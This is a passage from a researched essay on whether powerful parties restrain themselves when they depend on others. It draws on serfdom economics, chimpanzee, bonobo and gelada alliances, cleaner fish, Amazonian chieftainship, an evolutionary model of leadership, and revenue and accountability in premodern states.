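Estonian serfs had few places to go, because the German-speaking nobility controlled access to the towns and cooperated in returning runaways. Raster finds that this lack of alternatives strengthened the effect of scarcity, as the model predicts. After the abolition of serfdom in 1816–19, people could legally move if they registered with the police, and those who moved chose manors that demanded on average 2.28 fewer days of labor per haken each week.

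These two studies are good evidence that labor scarcity makes coercion worse where the law already binds workers, but they cannot show that it leads free societies to adopt serfdom. Employers can also respond to scarcity by finding a substitute for labor. Marczinek compared regions hit by the plague of 1708–12 with similar regions it missed, and found that the stricken regions shifted their exports towards goods that take more capital to make.

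### How the cost of force limits concessions

Suppose, as before, that a follower's work is worth 100 to a chief if he gives it freely. If the chief forces him, he works badly and yields only 80 after his food is subtracted. Guarding him takes another 30, which leaves the chief 50. Because the chief can get 50 by force, he will never give up more than 50 to keep a follower willing, however scarce followers become. When he could not use force and had only a poor replacement, the limit was 90.

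The most he will give up is 100 minus what he would get from a replacement or from force, whichever is larger.

| Situation | Net from a replacement | Net from force | Most the chief will give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replacement | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Poor replacement | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Poor replacement, guarding costs only 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Poor replacement, guarding costs 60 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
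| Poor replacement, forced work yields only 20 | 10 | −10 | 90 |

When the strong have only poor replacements for the workers they need, the cost of using force limits how much they coerce those workers. Anything that makes workers cheaper to guard lowers that cost, such as a law for returning runaways or an AI system that can watch every worker at once.

A good offer from elsewhere can even leave a follower worse off. If he could earn 60 with another chief and won't stay for less, his own chief would make 40 by paying him and 50 by forcing him, so the chief uses force. The offer protects the follower only if it also makes him harder to hold, perhaps because the other chief will hide him. If guarding him then costs 60, force nets only 20, so his chief will pay him 60 and keep 40. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a better alternative always reduces coercion, but workers in it can always run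 if they are prepared to suffer for it.

### Work that is hard to force

Defenders of the need view can reply that much work belongs in the last row of the table, because an overseer can't tell whether it is being done well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea's argument that slavery was common in work that takes effort and rare in work that takes care, because punishment is a poor way to make people careful. One of his examples is that some galleys used free crews because the best arrangement of oars required skilled rowers. Similarly, according to Klein and colleagues, Bohemian lords used forced labor for unskilled tasks that were easy to monitor, and paid servants and laborers to do tasks that needed more care or skill.

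Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest a different reason for the pattern. In their model, a worker who becomes more useful to her present employer attracts more coercion, so she avoids learning skills that are valuable only to him, prefers skills she could sell elsewhere, and may even want to sabotage his equipment. Coercion therefore works badly in a business that depends on workers learning its peculiarities. Blattman (2010), in *The economics of child soldiering*, applies related reasoning to rebel groups, arguing that capable recruits have good alternatives and will run away if their commanders coerce them, so threats work only on the less able.

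The reply holds for some work, but skill alone does not protect people from coercion. Domar notes that many slaves in the American South were skilled in crafts. Employers can also combine pay with force, as they do in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The two economists cite findings that forced laborers often received about as much income as comparable free ones. The paid laborers in Bohemia were often local serfs, who could not leave without permission.

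Both sides can agree on roughly when needing people should lead the strong to restrain themselves. Willing work has to be enough better than forced work to cover what willing workers ask for. The workers also need somewhere to go where people will take them in and not return them. That usually means the strong have to compete for workers, which lords largely stopped doing once rulers punished them for taking one another's peasants. Where these conditions are missing, a strong party that needs people has good reason to bind them. It may also be able to remove the conditions itself, as the Estonian nobles did when they closed the towns to runaways.

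## Dominant animals that rely on partners

A dominant animal cannot hire guards or press a ruler for laws against runaways, as a feudal lord could, so when it needs help it usually has to make helping benefit its partner. Animals should therefore provide a fairly clear test of whether needing others makes the strong hold back, although researchers cannot ask them about their motives. Chimpanzees are especially useful to study because a male often cannot win or keep alpha (top) rank without allies.

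### Chimpanzees who choose between rivals

In the 1970s the Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal watched three male chimpanzees compete for the top rank in a colony at the Arnhem zoo. Luit overthrew an older male, Yeroen, who then helped the younger Nikkie overthrow Luit. Yeroen could no longer lead alone, but Nikkie needed him to keep Luit from retaking the top rank. The partnership broke down in 1980, and Luit regained his position. Within months Yeroen and Nikkie attacked him at night in their sleeping quarters, and Luit died of his wounds.

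Toshisada Nishida saw a third male decide a similar contest among wild chimpanzees in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania. The group of 27 had only three adult males. The lowest-ranking of them had supported the alpha but switched to the second-ranking male, who attacked the alpha and took his place. The old alpha had been the only male to mate, and he lost that privilege completely. Nishida called the third male's behavior "allegiance fickleness" and thought it gave him real power, even though both rivals outranked him. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) notes that in small groups like these two, a male whom both rivals want as an ally mates more while the contest lasts.

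An ally has leverage because the alpha needs his support in fights, but in these cases the alpha also has reason to fear him. The ally can withhold his support by staying out of a fight, or he can change sides and help remove the alpha. Even the alpha's need for the ally comes mainly from fear of the other rival, and he would have much less use for allies if nobody could challenge him.

The number of males in a group also affects how much an alpha depends on any one ally. The alpha at Mahale had only two other males to turn to, and one of them wanted his place, so the alpha had no substitute for the other. In a group with a dozen males, an alpha can more easily replace an ally who asks for too much.

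### Why alphas do not father every infant

Alpha males usually father more infants than other males, but rarely all of them. Biologists explain this with two models. In the concession model, an alpha could stop the others from mating but lets some mate in exchange for favors. In the incomplete-control model, he would stop them if he could. Only the concession model describes restraint, since in the other the alpha already takes as much as his strength allows.

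*Comparable Overall Copulation Rates Yet Rank‐Biased Access to Likely Fertile Females*, a study of bonobos, gives two reasons why a male may fail to control mating. He can keep rivals away from one receptive female but not from several at once, and guarding even one becomes harder as the number of rivals grows.

*Male chimpanzees exchange political support for mating opportunities* (Duffy, Wrangham and Silk, 2007) reports evidence of concessions in the Kanyawara community in Uganda. The alpha was more tolerant of matings by males who had supported him in conflicts. This is the closest anyone has come to showing a trade, because the study looked at the service an alpha most needs. But it covered only one alpha, and the males who join his fights may also be bold ones he would find hard to stop from mating.

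In *Incomplete control and concessions explain mating skew in male chimpanzees*, Bray, Pusey and Gilby (2016) tested both models on several thousand matings at Gombe National Park in Tanzania, over 36 years and the reigns of eight alphas. If alphas lack control, they should lose more matings when more males and receptive females are around, and higher-ranking males among the rest should get more of those matings. If alphas make concessions, a male who spends more time grooming with the alpha should mate more often when the alpha is present and could stop him.

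All these predictions held, but the evidence for incomplete control was stronger. So alphas at Gombe probably lose some matings because they can't prevent them, and allow others. The grooming result doesn't show what an alpha gets in return. He may allow matings in exchange for help in future fights, or because he is more relaxed around males he knows well.

Mating doesn't always lead to offspring, so Feldblum and colleagues used genetic tests to find the fathers of 56 infants at Gombe. Alphas fathered only 20% of them, and males in each of the next nine ranks fathered roughly 7–10%. Among the other males, a bond with the alpha that was one standard deviation stronger went with 44% higher odds of fathering a given infant, with a plausible range from 3% to about 100%. A strong bond with the second-ranking male brought no detectable benefit, which makes it less likely that the alpha's friends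 fathered more infants just because they were sociable.

Males who had close ties with many others also fathered more infants, whether or not the alpha was among them. Like the third male at Mahale, these males tended to form coalitions with partners who did not join forces with each other. High rank by itself did not clearly help males below the alpha to father infants, although the incomplete-control model predicts that it should. The sample may have been too small to show the effect. Feldblum and colleagues also warn that some quality they didn't measure could make a male both popular and successful with females.

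Long-tailed macaques provide slightly stronger evidence that dominant males concede matings. Alpha males sometimes leave a female unguarded even when she is the only fertile one in the group, and *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status* found no sign that guarding drained their energy. One explanation is that alphas let other males mate, though guarding may have drawbacks that the study did not measure.

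Even a genuine concession could come from either need or fear. In *Chimpanzee males court friends in high places* (2016), a press release about the mating study at Gombe, Gilby suggests that a large alpha in firm control may gain little from favors, while a smaller one may use them to placate subordinates, which would be restraint from fear, or to earn their support, which would be restraint from need. Who gets the favors should show which it is, because a frightened alpha should favor his most dangerous rivals, while one who needs help should favor males who are useful in a fight but unlikely to replace him.

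Ntologi, a chimpanzee who led a group at Mahale for most of the 1980s and early 1990s, seems to have used favors to reward allies rather than to appease rivals. Nishida and his colleagues saw him share meat with older and middle-ranking males, but not with the second-ranking male or with young males who were rising in rank. He was only one animal, though, and the way he shared meat may not show how far he tolerated mating by other males.

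### Gelada leaders and their followers

In geladas, grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, it is a little easier to tell whether a dominant male tolerates other males because he needs them or because he fears them. A leader male lives with a group of females, and bachelor males try to take them from him. Some leaders tolerate subordinate males, who help drive the bachelors off. Researchers with the University of Michigan Gelada Research Project watched these groups for five years and found that leaders with subordinates kept their position longer and, as a result, each fathered an average of three more offspring over his lifetime.

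These leaders did better with a subordinate than without one, so need is a more natural explanation for their tolerance than fear. If subordinates were only a threat, leaders would do better without them. The pattern could also arise because the strongest leaders attract subordinates, or because leaders who last longer have more time to acquire them. But subordinates help defend the group, so they probably do benefit the leader.

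It is less clear that leaders let subordinates mate in return for this help. Subordinates who mate stay in the group much longer, and the psychologist Thore Bergman, one of the researchers, suggests in a press release carried by eNewsPF that leaders may allow mating as a "staying incentive". But subordinates may instead mate without the leader's consent, according to the release. Leaders may not need to offer matings at all, since a follower with nowhere better to go may stay for very little. Hamadryas baboon leaders also tolerate followers but still appear to keep the females to themselves, according to Chowdhury and colleagues (2015).

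### When subordinates attack the strong

Alphas also risk being killed by their own group, even after they lose their rank. In 2011 four males at Mahale killed the reigning alpha, Pimu, after he started a fight with the second-ranking male. Ntologi, despite his generosity, lost his rank in 1995, and observers later found him dying of wounds, apparently from an attack by males of his own group. At Fongoli in Senegal, a male named Foudouko lost the top rank after his main ally was injured. He lived at the edge of the group for about five years, and in 2013 other members killed him.

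These deaths show that Hobbes's rough equality can exist among chimpanzees too, but three deaths are too few to show that the danger makes living alphas more tolerant. Two of the victims had already lost the top rank, so an alpha may learn above all to keep his allies, which he could do by sharing more with them or by treating everyone else worse.

Female bonobos are smaller and weaker than males, yet they routinely control them by threat. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that males gave way in 61% of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes in six wild communities. The figure ranged from 18% in one community in one year to 100% in another.

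To explain the variation, Surbeck and colleagues looked at how often females attacked together, which ranged from about once in 11 days in one community to once in 200 days in another. Males were the targets in 85% of these attacks. Females had more power over males in the communities and years in which they attacked together more often. Neither the proportion of males nor the number of females who were sexually receptive at the same time made a detectable difference.

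The threat of a joint attack seems to matter more than the injuries it causes. Of 57 joint attacks on male bonobos in two communities between 2016 and 2018, at most two caused injuries. But other attacks have been severe, and a male sometimes stays away from his community for weeks afterwards. Male chimpanzees often use force to obtain matings, but the male bonobos that researchers have studied do not.

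This is fairly strong evidence for restraint out of fear, but the link between coalitions and power was weaker in some versions of the statistical analysis, and females who already dominate males may be more willing to attack them. Need may also play a part, because in one of these communities a female was more likely to win against a male when her sexual swelling was largest.

Female coalitions have not made mating more equal among male bonobos. Alphas fathered nine of 11 infants in two groups at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *Paternity and kin structure among neighbouring groups in wild bonobos at Wamba*. That is a larger share than chimpanzee alphas usually get. Under the incomplete-control model, the share should be smaller, because several bonobo females are often receptive at once, which should make them harder to guard. Possible explanations are that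 females prefer the alpha and that mothers help their sons to mate.

### Females who control mating

A male depends on a female to mate, and in some species he cannot force her to. Spotted hyenas are the extreme case, because the shape of the female's genitals makes mating impossible without her full cooperation. Female fossas, cat-like predators from Madagascar, mate high in trees, where males have trouble reaching them.

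Two large comparisons of primates examine whether this kind of control gives females power more generally. *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* (Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari, 2023) classified 79 species from published descriptions and found that males had more power in 58% of them. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) gathered data on 253 populations of 121 species, including figures for 151 populations on who won conflicts between the sexes. Males won more than 90% of these conflicts in 25 populations, females did in 20, and neither sex did in the other 106.

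| Trait | Lewis and colleagues | Huchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Males much larger, with longer canine teeth | More male power | More male power |
| Many females for each male | More male power | More male power |
| Females fertile at the same time | More male power | More male power |
| Living in trees | Not tested | More female power |
| Females forming coalitions | Not tested | No clear link |

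Where males and females have bodies and teeth of similar size, females win a median of 84% of conflicts with males, but the advantage shifts rapidly to males once they are more than 50% heavier. This fits the idea that leverage works only where force doesn't. It could equally be explained by roughly equal strength, because a female as large as a male can fight back as well as refuse to mate.

The supply of mates is better evidence of leverage, because it changes the value of a female's cooperation without making her stronger. Lewis and colleagues estimate that a species with equal numbers of adult males and females has only about a 20% chance of male-biased power. Male-biased power becomes the more likely outcome once two or more females are fertile at once more than about 5% of the time. Emerson's theory would predict this, because a male who can approach another fertile female has an alternative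 to the first.

Huchard and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a single male has trouble monopolizing several fertile females at once. They found the same pattern as Lewis and colleagues, but caution that the number of females in a group and how long each is receptive may confound the result. The effect of sex ratio may also arise because males fight one another more where they are numerous, and those who keep losing start to give way to females too. Huchard and colleagues found only weak support for this explanation, since female power did not rise consistently with the share of conflicts that were between males.

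Their finding on coalitions seems to contradict the bonobo study, but both can be right. Female bonobos presumably have similar control over mating in every community, so the effect of coalitions is easier to see when comparing bonobo communities than when comparing species, which differ in many other ways that could hide it.

Patas monkeys, a ground-dwelling African species, may be the best case of leverage overcoming strength. The males are far larger than the females, yet Lewis and colleagues classify the species as one without male-biased power. They think the reason may be its very short mating season, when outside males join the group and females can be choosy. But the effect is unreliable, since the share of conflicts that females win ranges from none in some populations to 61% in others.

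Leverage may also earn a female more deference than it earns her food. Verreaux's sifakas are lemurs in which the sexes are about the same size and females are fertile for at most four days a year. In *Variation in Female Leverage*, Lewis, Bueno and Di Fiore (2022) recorded conflicts in ten groups during about 14,000 hours of observation. Males made 96% of the submissive gestures and calls between the sexes, but females won only a third of the conflicts. Males did not necessarily win the rest, because a conflict counted as neutral if neither animal moved away.

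The males' deference matched quite closely how much they needed what a female could offer. They were more submissive in the mating season, when females were scarce, and toward females who had already raised young. But their submission often required nothing more than a call.

### Cleaner fish in the mouths of predators

The cleaner wrasse is a reef fish about as long as a finger. It eats parasites off larger fish, including groupers that could swallow it, and swims into their mouths to do so. A cleaner has no allies and no way to do a grouper serious harm, so the grouper spares it almost entirely because it needs the cleaning.

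Cleaner fish provide a valuable service by removing parasites from other fish. For *Cleaner fish really do clean* (1999), Alexandra Grutter kept caged fish on reefs with cleaners and on reefs from which she had removed the cleaners. The fish without cleaners soon carried about four times as many parasites. For *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish Communities* (2011), Waldie and colleagues kept cleaners off small reefs in Australia for eight and a half years. Those reefs then had 37% fewer resident fish than similar reefs with cleaners.

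The biologist Robert Trivers (1971) argued in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* that a predator gains more by returning to a cleaner fish than by eating it. He retold the zoologist Heini Hediger's story of a grouper that had lived alone in a tank for six years and snapped up anything that fell in. When Hediger added a cleaner, the grouper opened its mouth and let the fish swim in and out. It could hardly have learned this from experience. Presumably natural selection favored groupers that spared their cleaners, so an individual grouper can show restraint without weighing what it would lose.

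Predators may spare cleaners partly out of need and partly because being stroked by a cleaner's fins calms them. *Cleaner fish use tactile dancing behavior as a preconflict management strategy* (Grutter, 2004) found that cleaners stroked hungry predators more than well-fed ones. In the aquarium experiments in *Cleaner fish cause predators to reduce aggression toward bystanders at cleaning stations* (Cheney, Bshary and Grutter, 2008), predators also chased other prey less when a cleaner was present, though they had no obvious need for those fish. Calming a predator would protect the cleaner even if the predator had few parasites to remove.

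Cleaners would rather eat the protective mucus on a fish's skin than its parasites, but they take less mucus from predators than from harmless fish. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) tested what makes cleaners hold back. They offered cleaners a plate of fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners prefer. When a cleaner ate the prawn, the experimenters either chased it with the plate or took the plate away. Cleaners learned to eat against their preference in both cases, so either the threat of punishment or the loss of a partner can restrain them.

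By comparison, the predator gives up little by showing restraint. A grouper that spares a cleaner misses one small meal, and the cleaner's reward is parasites that the grouper wants removed anyway. Unlike a chief with his followers, the grouper also cannot hold a cleaner captive and make it work.

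## Chiefs whose followers can leave

Many chiefs in small societies have no guards or prisons, so a family that dislikes its chief can leave and join another. Comparing these chiefs with ones whose followers can't leave helps show how much a leader's restraint depends on needing followers and how much on the followers' ability to leave.

The best-known example comes from the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who traveled with bands of Nambikwara in western Brazil in 1938. *The Social and Psychological Aspects of Chieftainship in a Primitive Tribe* (Lévi-Strauss 1944) describes a chief who had to plan the band's route in the dry season, find food and always have something to give away, but could not force anyone to do anything. If he was stingy, claimed too many women or led people to places with little food, families left for other bands. If too few people stayed to feed and defend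 themselves, he would have to join another band himself. Families had plenty of room to leave, since the Nambikwara were few and their land was about half the size of France (Lévi-Strauss 1949, *La politique étrangère d'une société primitive*).

In return the chief could have several wives, while most men had one. Lévi-Strauss saw this as an exchange, in which other men accepted poorer chances of marriage and got a leader who looked after them. He concluded that the chief's power came from his followers' consent and went no further than they allowed.

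Later fieldwork complicated Lévi-Strauss's account. According to the foreword to Kracke's *Leadership in Lowland South America* (1993), David Price argued that Nambikwara leadership was better understood as kinship than as politics, and that authoritarian leaders could emerge when a group was in constant danger. Researchers have revised virtually all of Lévi-Strauss's South American results, according to *Amazonia and the Progress of Ethnology*, but his claim that followers stay by choice has held up fairly well. Kracke lists it among features that many societies in the region share, even where the chief inherits his position.

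### Chiefs in debt to their people

Lévi-Strauss's student Pierre Clastres rejected the idea of a fair exchange. In *Society Against the State*, he argued that a chief's gifts and speeches could never match the value of the wives he received. He thought the group deliberately excluded its chief from the exchanges that bound everyone else, which left him with no power over anyone. In *Archeology of Violence* (1980), he described the chief as owing his people for his position and unable to pay off that debt while he remains chief. Clastres thought a state exists once the debt is reversed and people owe tribute to their ruler.

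Some Amazonian headmen were far from powerless, which is a problem for Clastres. A gentle manner can also hide a good deal of power. Kracke mentions a Shavante leader, Apewen, who was said to dominate his village by terror, although even he was conciliatory in public. Among the Yanomamö, one headman was a tyrant, while another in a nearby village led mostly by example.

Marriage also tied some followers to their headman. Among the Kagwahiv, whom Kracke studied, a young man owed his father-in-law about five years of service. A headman's sons-in-law therefore formed the core of his group, and they could not easily leave during that time. Afterwards, a man who liked his father-in-law's leadership often stayed, unless he had better prospects elsewhere.

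Clastres's explanation is also hard to separate from a simpler one, that chiefs were weak because people could leave them. If custom keeps a chief weak, he should stay weak when leaving becomes difficult, but if the threat of departure keeps him weak, he should start to take more.

### What leaders provide and receive

*Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies* (2020) provides some evidence on how common powerless leaders are. Garfield, Syme and Hagen read 1,212 passages about leaders in 59 mostly nonindustrial cultures, chosen to represent different regions of the world, and recorded which of 109 features of leadership each passage mentioned. The table converts some of their percentages into numbers of cultures.

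| Feature mentioned in at least one passage | Cultures (of 59) |
|---|---|
| Leaders resolve conflicts | 46 |
| Leaders gain material resources | 41 |
| Leaders gain status | 39 |
| Leaders are generous | 36 |
| Leaders have coercive authority | 35 |
| Followers gain material resources | 28 |
| Leaders lose status | 27 |
| Leaders lose material resources | 23 |
| Leaders lack coercive authority | 22 |
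| Followers lose material resources | 22 |
| Followers receive services | 21 |
| Followers provide services | 15 |

Leaders who can coerce people are common, even outside industrial societies, but passages about hunter-gatherers were more likely than others to describe leaders without that power. This fits the idea that easy departure restrains leaders, though hunter-gatherers also have the weapons that Boehm emphasized, which could restrain leaders too. Few passages described leaders controlling where the group moved or who joined it, so most of these leaders may have had little power to stop people from leaving.

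The figures have to be read cautiously because a single passage was enough for a culture to count, and an ethnographer who never mentioned generosity may have been writing about something else. A culture can also count as having both kinds of leader. Garfield and colleagues found more evidence of benefits than of drawbacks for both leaders and followers, but they could not compare the size of the two, so we can't tell from their data whether leaders take less than they could.

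The rewards for leading are often social. In *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, Price and van Vugt argue that followers repay a leader's services with prestige. Prestige seems to be worth having. In *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues (2019) tracked men's cooperation over eight years and found that men of higher status gained more cooperation partners. A leader who drives followers away would lose some of these social rewards as well as the followers' work.

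### A model of followers who can move

In *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and despotism*, Powers and Lehmann (2014) used a computer simulation to study how people used to equality could have ended up under despots, and why anyone would follow a despot before he had an army to force them.

The simulated people live on 50 patches of land. Each person inherits four traits from a parent, with a 1% chance of a random change in each:

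- whether they accept a leader at all
- what share of any surplus they would keep if they led
- the largest share they would let a leader keep before their children leave (strictly, the children inherit this limit and act on it)
- how likely they are to move if they live without a leader.

In each generation, one of the people on a patch who accept leadership becomes leader at random. The group then tries to produce a surplus, for example by digging an irrigation canal. A group of n people succeeds with probability

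e^(−gn)

where g measures how quickly coordination gets harder as the group grows. Powers and Lehmann set g at 0.01 for groups with a leader and, in one set of runs, at 0.1 for groups without one. A group of 40 then succeeds 67% of the time with a leader but less than 2% of the time without. This is why people may do better under a leader even if he keeps much of the surplus.

The leader uses his share to have more children. The rest of the surplus raises the number of people the land can support. The table is calculated from the model's equations for a group of 40 that has produced a surplus. It shows birth rates before crowding reduces them, and a follower's is always 2.

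| Share the leader keeps | Leader's birth rate | People the land supports (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 100 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 83 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 53 |

A greedier leader has more children, but his group has less room to grow, and a smaller group produces less surplus. His followers' children also leave if he kept more than they will tolerate. They may die on the way, and those who survive arrive on another patch chosen at random.

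In Powers and Lehmann's model, when moving carried no risk, followers evolved to leave readily, and leaders evolved to share most of the surplus. When movers had a 20% chance of dying, followers evolved to tolerate leaders who kept more, and leaders kept a much larger share. The same pattern held across the full range of risks. In the runs where leaders were little help (g was 0.02 without a leader), people who refused to have a leader won out at both levels of risk.

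The leader's need for followers hardly changes between these runs, since the same number of people produces the same surplus whether moving is safe or deadly. If anything, he needs his present followers more when moving is dangerous, because fewer newcomers survive to replace them, yet he takes more from them. The earlier follower had an offer of 15 from another chief. If he would lose 10 by moving, he will accept as little as 5 to stay, even though his own chief would still lose 90 if he left.

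Population growth makes it harder to escape from leadership altogether. In one set of model runs, groups without leaders settled at about 40 people, while groups whose leaders shared generously grew to about 80. The larger group crowds out anyone who tries to live on the same patch without a leader. By the model's equations, a few such people surrounded by 20 who accept a leader would have about 1.25 surviving children each and increase, but surrounded by 80 they would have about 0.6 each and die out. When Powers and Lehmann made surpluses add little to the population, people adopted leaders but later abandoned them.

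The model shows that this history is possible, not that it happened. Its followers have fewer options than real people. They cannot gang up on a bad chief or look for a generous one before they move. Being able to look first would presumably restrain leaders further. Powers and Lehmann represent a leader's power to coerce only as the number of extra children he can have. When they raised that number, leaders kept more, however hard it was for followers to move.

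### Places that were hard to leave

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in 1970 that states arose where geography stopped people from escaping. In coastal Peru, farmland lay in narrow valleys surrounded by land that was hard to live on, so villagers who lost a war had nowhere to go and had to pay tribute to the winners. In most of the Amazon forest, people could find plenty of farmland elsewhere, and states did not develop as readily. Powers and Lehmann cite this in support of their model, along with a similar argument about Egypt, where deserts on both sides of the Nile made it hard to leave.

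In a chapter of Kracke's book, Carneiro supports his case with an exception inside Amazonia. The banks of the Amazon were more fertile than the forest behind them, because floods left new soil there every year, and the river was full of food. When the Spanish friar Gaspar de Carvajal traveled down the river in 1542, he passed for two days and nights through the crowded lands of one overlord, Machiparo. Carneiro thinks people fought over the riverbank as it filled up, and that defeated villages stayed and paid tribute because they had nowhere as good to go.

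Powerful chiefs also arose on the Mojos plain in what is now Bolivia, where people were similarly crowded. A Manasí chief's subjects there worked two large fields for him, and he took a share of all their fish and game. Nobody dared leave the village without his permission. So difficulty in leaving may be partly a result of a chief's power as well as a cause of it.

Carneiro disagrees with Powers and Lehmann about how chiefs became powerful. In their model, a leader starts by helping his group produce more and gradually keeps a larger share. Carneiro calls handing out food a "dead end" that earns a chief affection but no power, and thinks winning wars gave chiefs the power to keep food for themselves. Both accounts imply that a chief can take much from people only when they find it hard to leave. But Carneiro had little direct evidence of how the river chiefdoms formed, because they collapsed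 soon after Europeans arrived, before anyone recorded in detail how they worked.

Another explanation is that hierarchy depended on whether food could be seized. Farmers harvest cereals all at once and store them, so a ruler's men can take the grain. Many root crops can stay in the ground until they are needed, and some, such as cassava, rot soon after harvest. In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) found, using several datasets covering thousands of years, that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while more productive land had no similar effect. Hierarchies were more likely to develop where cereals had a larger advantage over roots and tubers. In a University of Warwick press release (2022), Mayshar calls land well suited to productive root crops "a curse of plenty" because it prevented states from emerging.

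This is a serious problem for Carneiro's comparison between Peru and the Amazon. The main crop in most of Amazonia was cassava, while Peruvian valley farmers also grew maize, so the two regions differed both in how easily rulers could seize food and in how easily people could leave. Egypt's farmers grew cereals too. Even the Amazon riverbank had food worth seizing. In 1560 a Spanish expedition found fenced ponds at Machiparo's village holding 6,000 or 7,000 live turtles.

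But Mayshar and colleagues tested whether productive land explains hierarchy, not whether trapped people are easier to exploit. Both explanations may be right. If food is easy to seize, a chief can take what he wants without his followers' cooperation, and if they have nowhere to go, they can't leave and grow their next harvest elsewhere. Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022), in *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, suggest that food storage and weapons helped bring about absolute rule by letting one person control large quantities of resources.

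### War and the danger of leaving

War also helps separate the effect of a chief's need for his followers from the effect of their ability to leave. A chief at war needs his followers more than usual, because each family that goes leaves him with fewer fighters. But Carneiro found that Amazonian chiefs often had far more power in wartime, which suggests that need alone is not enough to restrain a chief. One Miranha chief had a man shot with arrows for failing to summon allies before an attack, which he could not have done in peacetime.

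Nearby enemies make it dangerous for a family to set out alone, which would explain why followers put up with such treatment and why Price found authoritarian leaders in groups under constant threat. But people may also accept orders in war because obedience helps them win. Carneiro quotes an account of the Island Caribs, who recognized no superiors in peacetime but elected captains when they went to war.

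The Kagwahiv changed in the opposite direction. Until they made peace with Brazilians in the early 1920s, they were headhunters, and certain chiefs took firm command of other headmen in wartime. Half a century later, the most successful headmen were unobtrusive and looked for consensus. Kracke thinks both styles had existed all along and that peace favored the gentler one. That is compatible with followers finding it easier to leave, but peace had also ended the wars in which chiefs took command.

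### Followers who may become enemies

When a family leaves, the chief loses its labor and may gain an enemy. Clastres describes a latent hostility between neighboring communities, and a family that joins a neighboring community makes it stronger. A chief may therefore be generous partly because he fears what his followers would do after leaving. The Nambikwara chief whose band became too small would have had trouble both feeding and defending it, and we don't know which worried him more.

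A chief who fears his followers should treat them differently from one who only needs their work. If he only needs their work, he loses just as much whether they join a rival or settle a month's walk away. If he fears them, he should be most generous to families with relatives in a hostile band, and he may be glad to see others move far away.

In theory, followers' ability to leave can restrain a leader even without any such fear. Nobody fights in Powers and Lehmann's model, so followers who leave can't come back to hurt their old leader. He still shares most of the surplus when moving is easy, because the surplus would shrink without followers.

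## Rulers and their need for taxpayers and soldiers

A village chief loses a family's labor when the family leaves. Most kings' subjects had to go much farther to escape, and kings had officials and soldiers to collect what they were owed. But kings also needed far more from their subjects than a chief does, because armies need money and men. If need restrains the strong, a ruler who lives on his subjects' taxes should treat them better than one who has another source of income.

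### Taxpayers in thirty early states

The political scientist Margaret Levi argued that rulers who depend on taxpayers have to offer them something in return. Forcing everyone to pay is expensive, so a ruler saves money if most people comply more or less willingly. Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, tested her prediction on 30 states, from ancient Egypt to nineteenth-century African kingdoms.

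The two anthropologists first sorted each state's revenue by source. They counted it as internal if it came from most of the population, for instance through taxes on harvests and local markets or through labor that households owed. External revenue came from narrower sources under the ruler's control, such as his own estates, conquered lands, foreign trade or palace slaves. Fourteen states relied mainly on external revenue, nine on internal revenue and seven on a mixture. The last two groups differed little, so Blanton and Fargher combined them.

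They then gave each state three scores. The public goods score covered things like roads, water supplies, public safety and food distribution, and was higher if most households benefited. The bureaucratization score reflected whether people could complain about officials, whether anyone punished corrupt ones, and how officials got their posts and pay. The score for control over the ruler reflected, among other things, whether anyone could judge and remove him, whether others limited his use of the state's wealth, and how modestly he lived.

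| Score (possible range) | Average, external revenue | Average, internal or mixed revenue | Correlation with revenue source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (10–30) | 13.2 | 20.1 | 0.79 |
| Bureaucratization (5–15) | 8.0 | 11.0 | 0.61 |
| Control over the ruler (6–18) | 8.7 | 11.4 | 0.44 |

Rulers who needed taxpayers clearly provided more for them. This is only partly evidence of restraint, because a ruler who taxes harvests also gains from irrigation. Control over the ruler is closer to what restraint means, but it has the weakest link with revenue.

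The scores of individual states show that this link is loose. Seven of the 16 states with internal or mixed revenue scored 12 or more for control over the ruler, compared with one of the other 14. But eight of the 16 scored below 10. Tibet lived mainly on internal revenue and got the lowest possible score, while Lamu, a trading town on the East African coast with mainly external revenue, scored 14.5. Limits on a ruler seem more likely when the ruler needs taxpayers, but they are far from guaranteed.

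Blanton and Fargher also tried to measure how easily people could leave each state, but the results were mixed and hard to interpret. So the ability to leave, which seems to restrain chiefs, may matter less once rulers govern large territories.

A comparison of this kind can't show which came first. Rulers may accept limits because they need taxes, or people may pay taxes more readily to rulers who already accept limits. *Collective action, premodern good government* (2024), a later review of the same research, acknowledges that the method does not trace historical sequences. It also reports that the more autocratic states had more rebellions and other violent opposition. If fear of revolt were the main restraint on rulers, those who faced the most revolts might be the most careful, but bad government also provokes revolts, and people whose threats are believed may never have to carry them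 out.

### Kings who could compel attendance

Medieval England fits this pattern badly. Blanton and Fargher classify its revenue in 1327–36 as mainly external, presumably in part because of wool duties, and they give it only 8.5 for control over the ruler. Yet its parliament later became the standard example of taxpayers limiting a king.

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that Parliament took hold because English kings were already strong enough to make people attend it, including the nobles. This is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation, which is that the kings ran short of money for their wars and had to grant rights in exchange for taxes.

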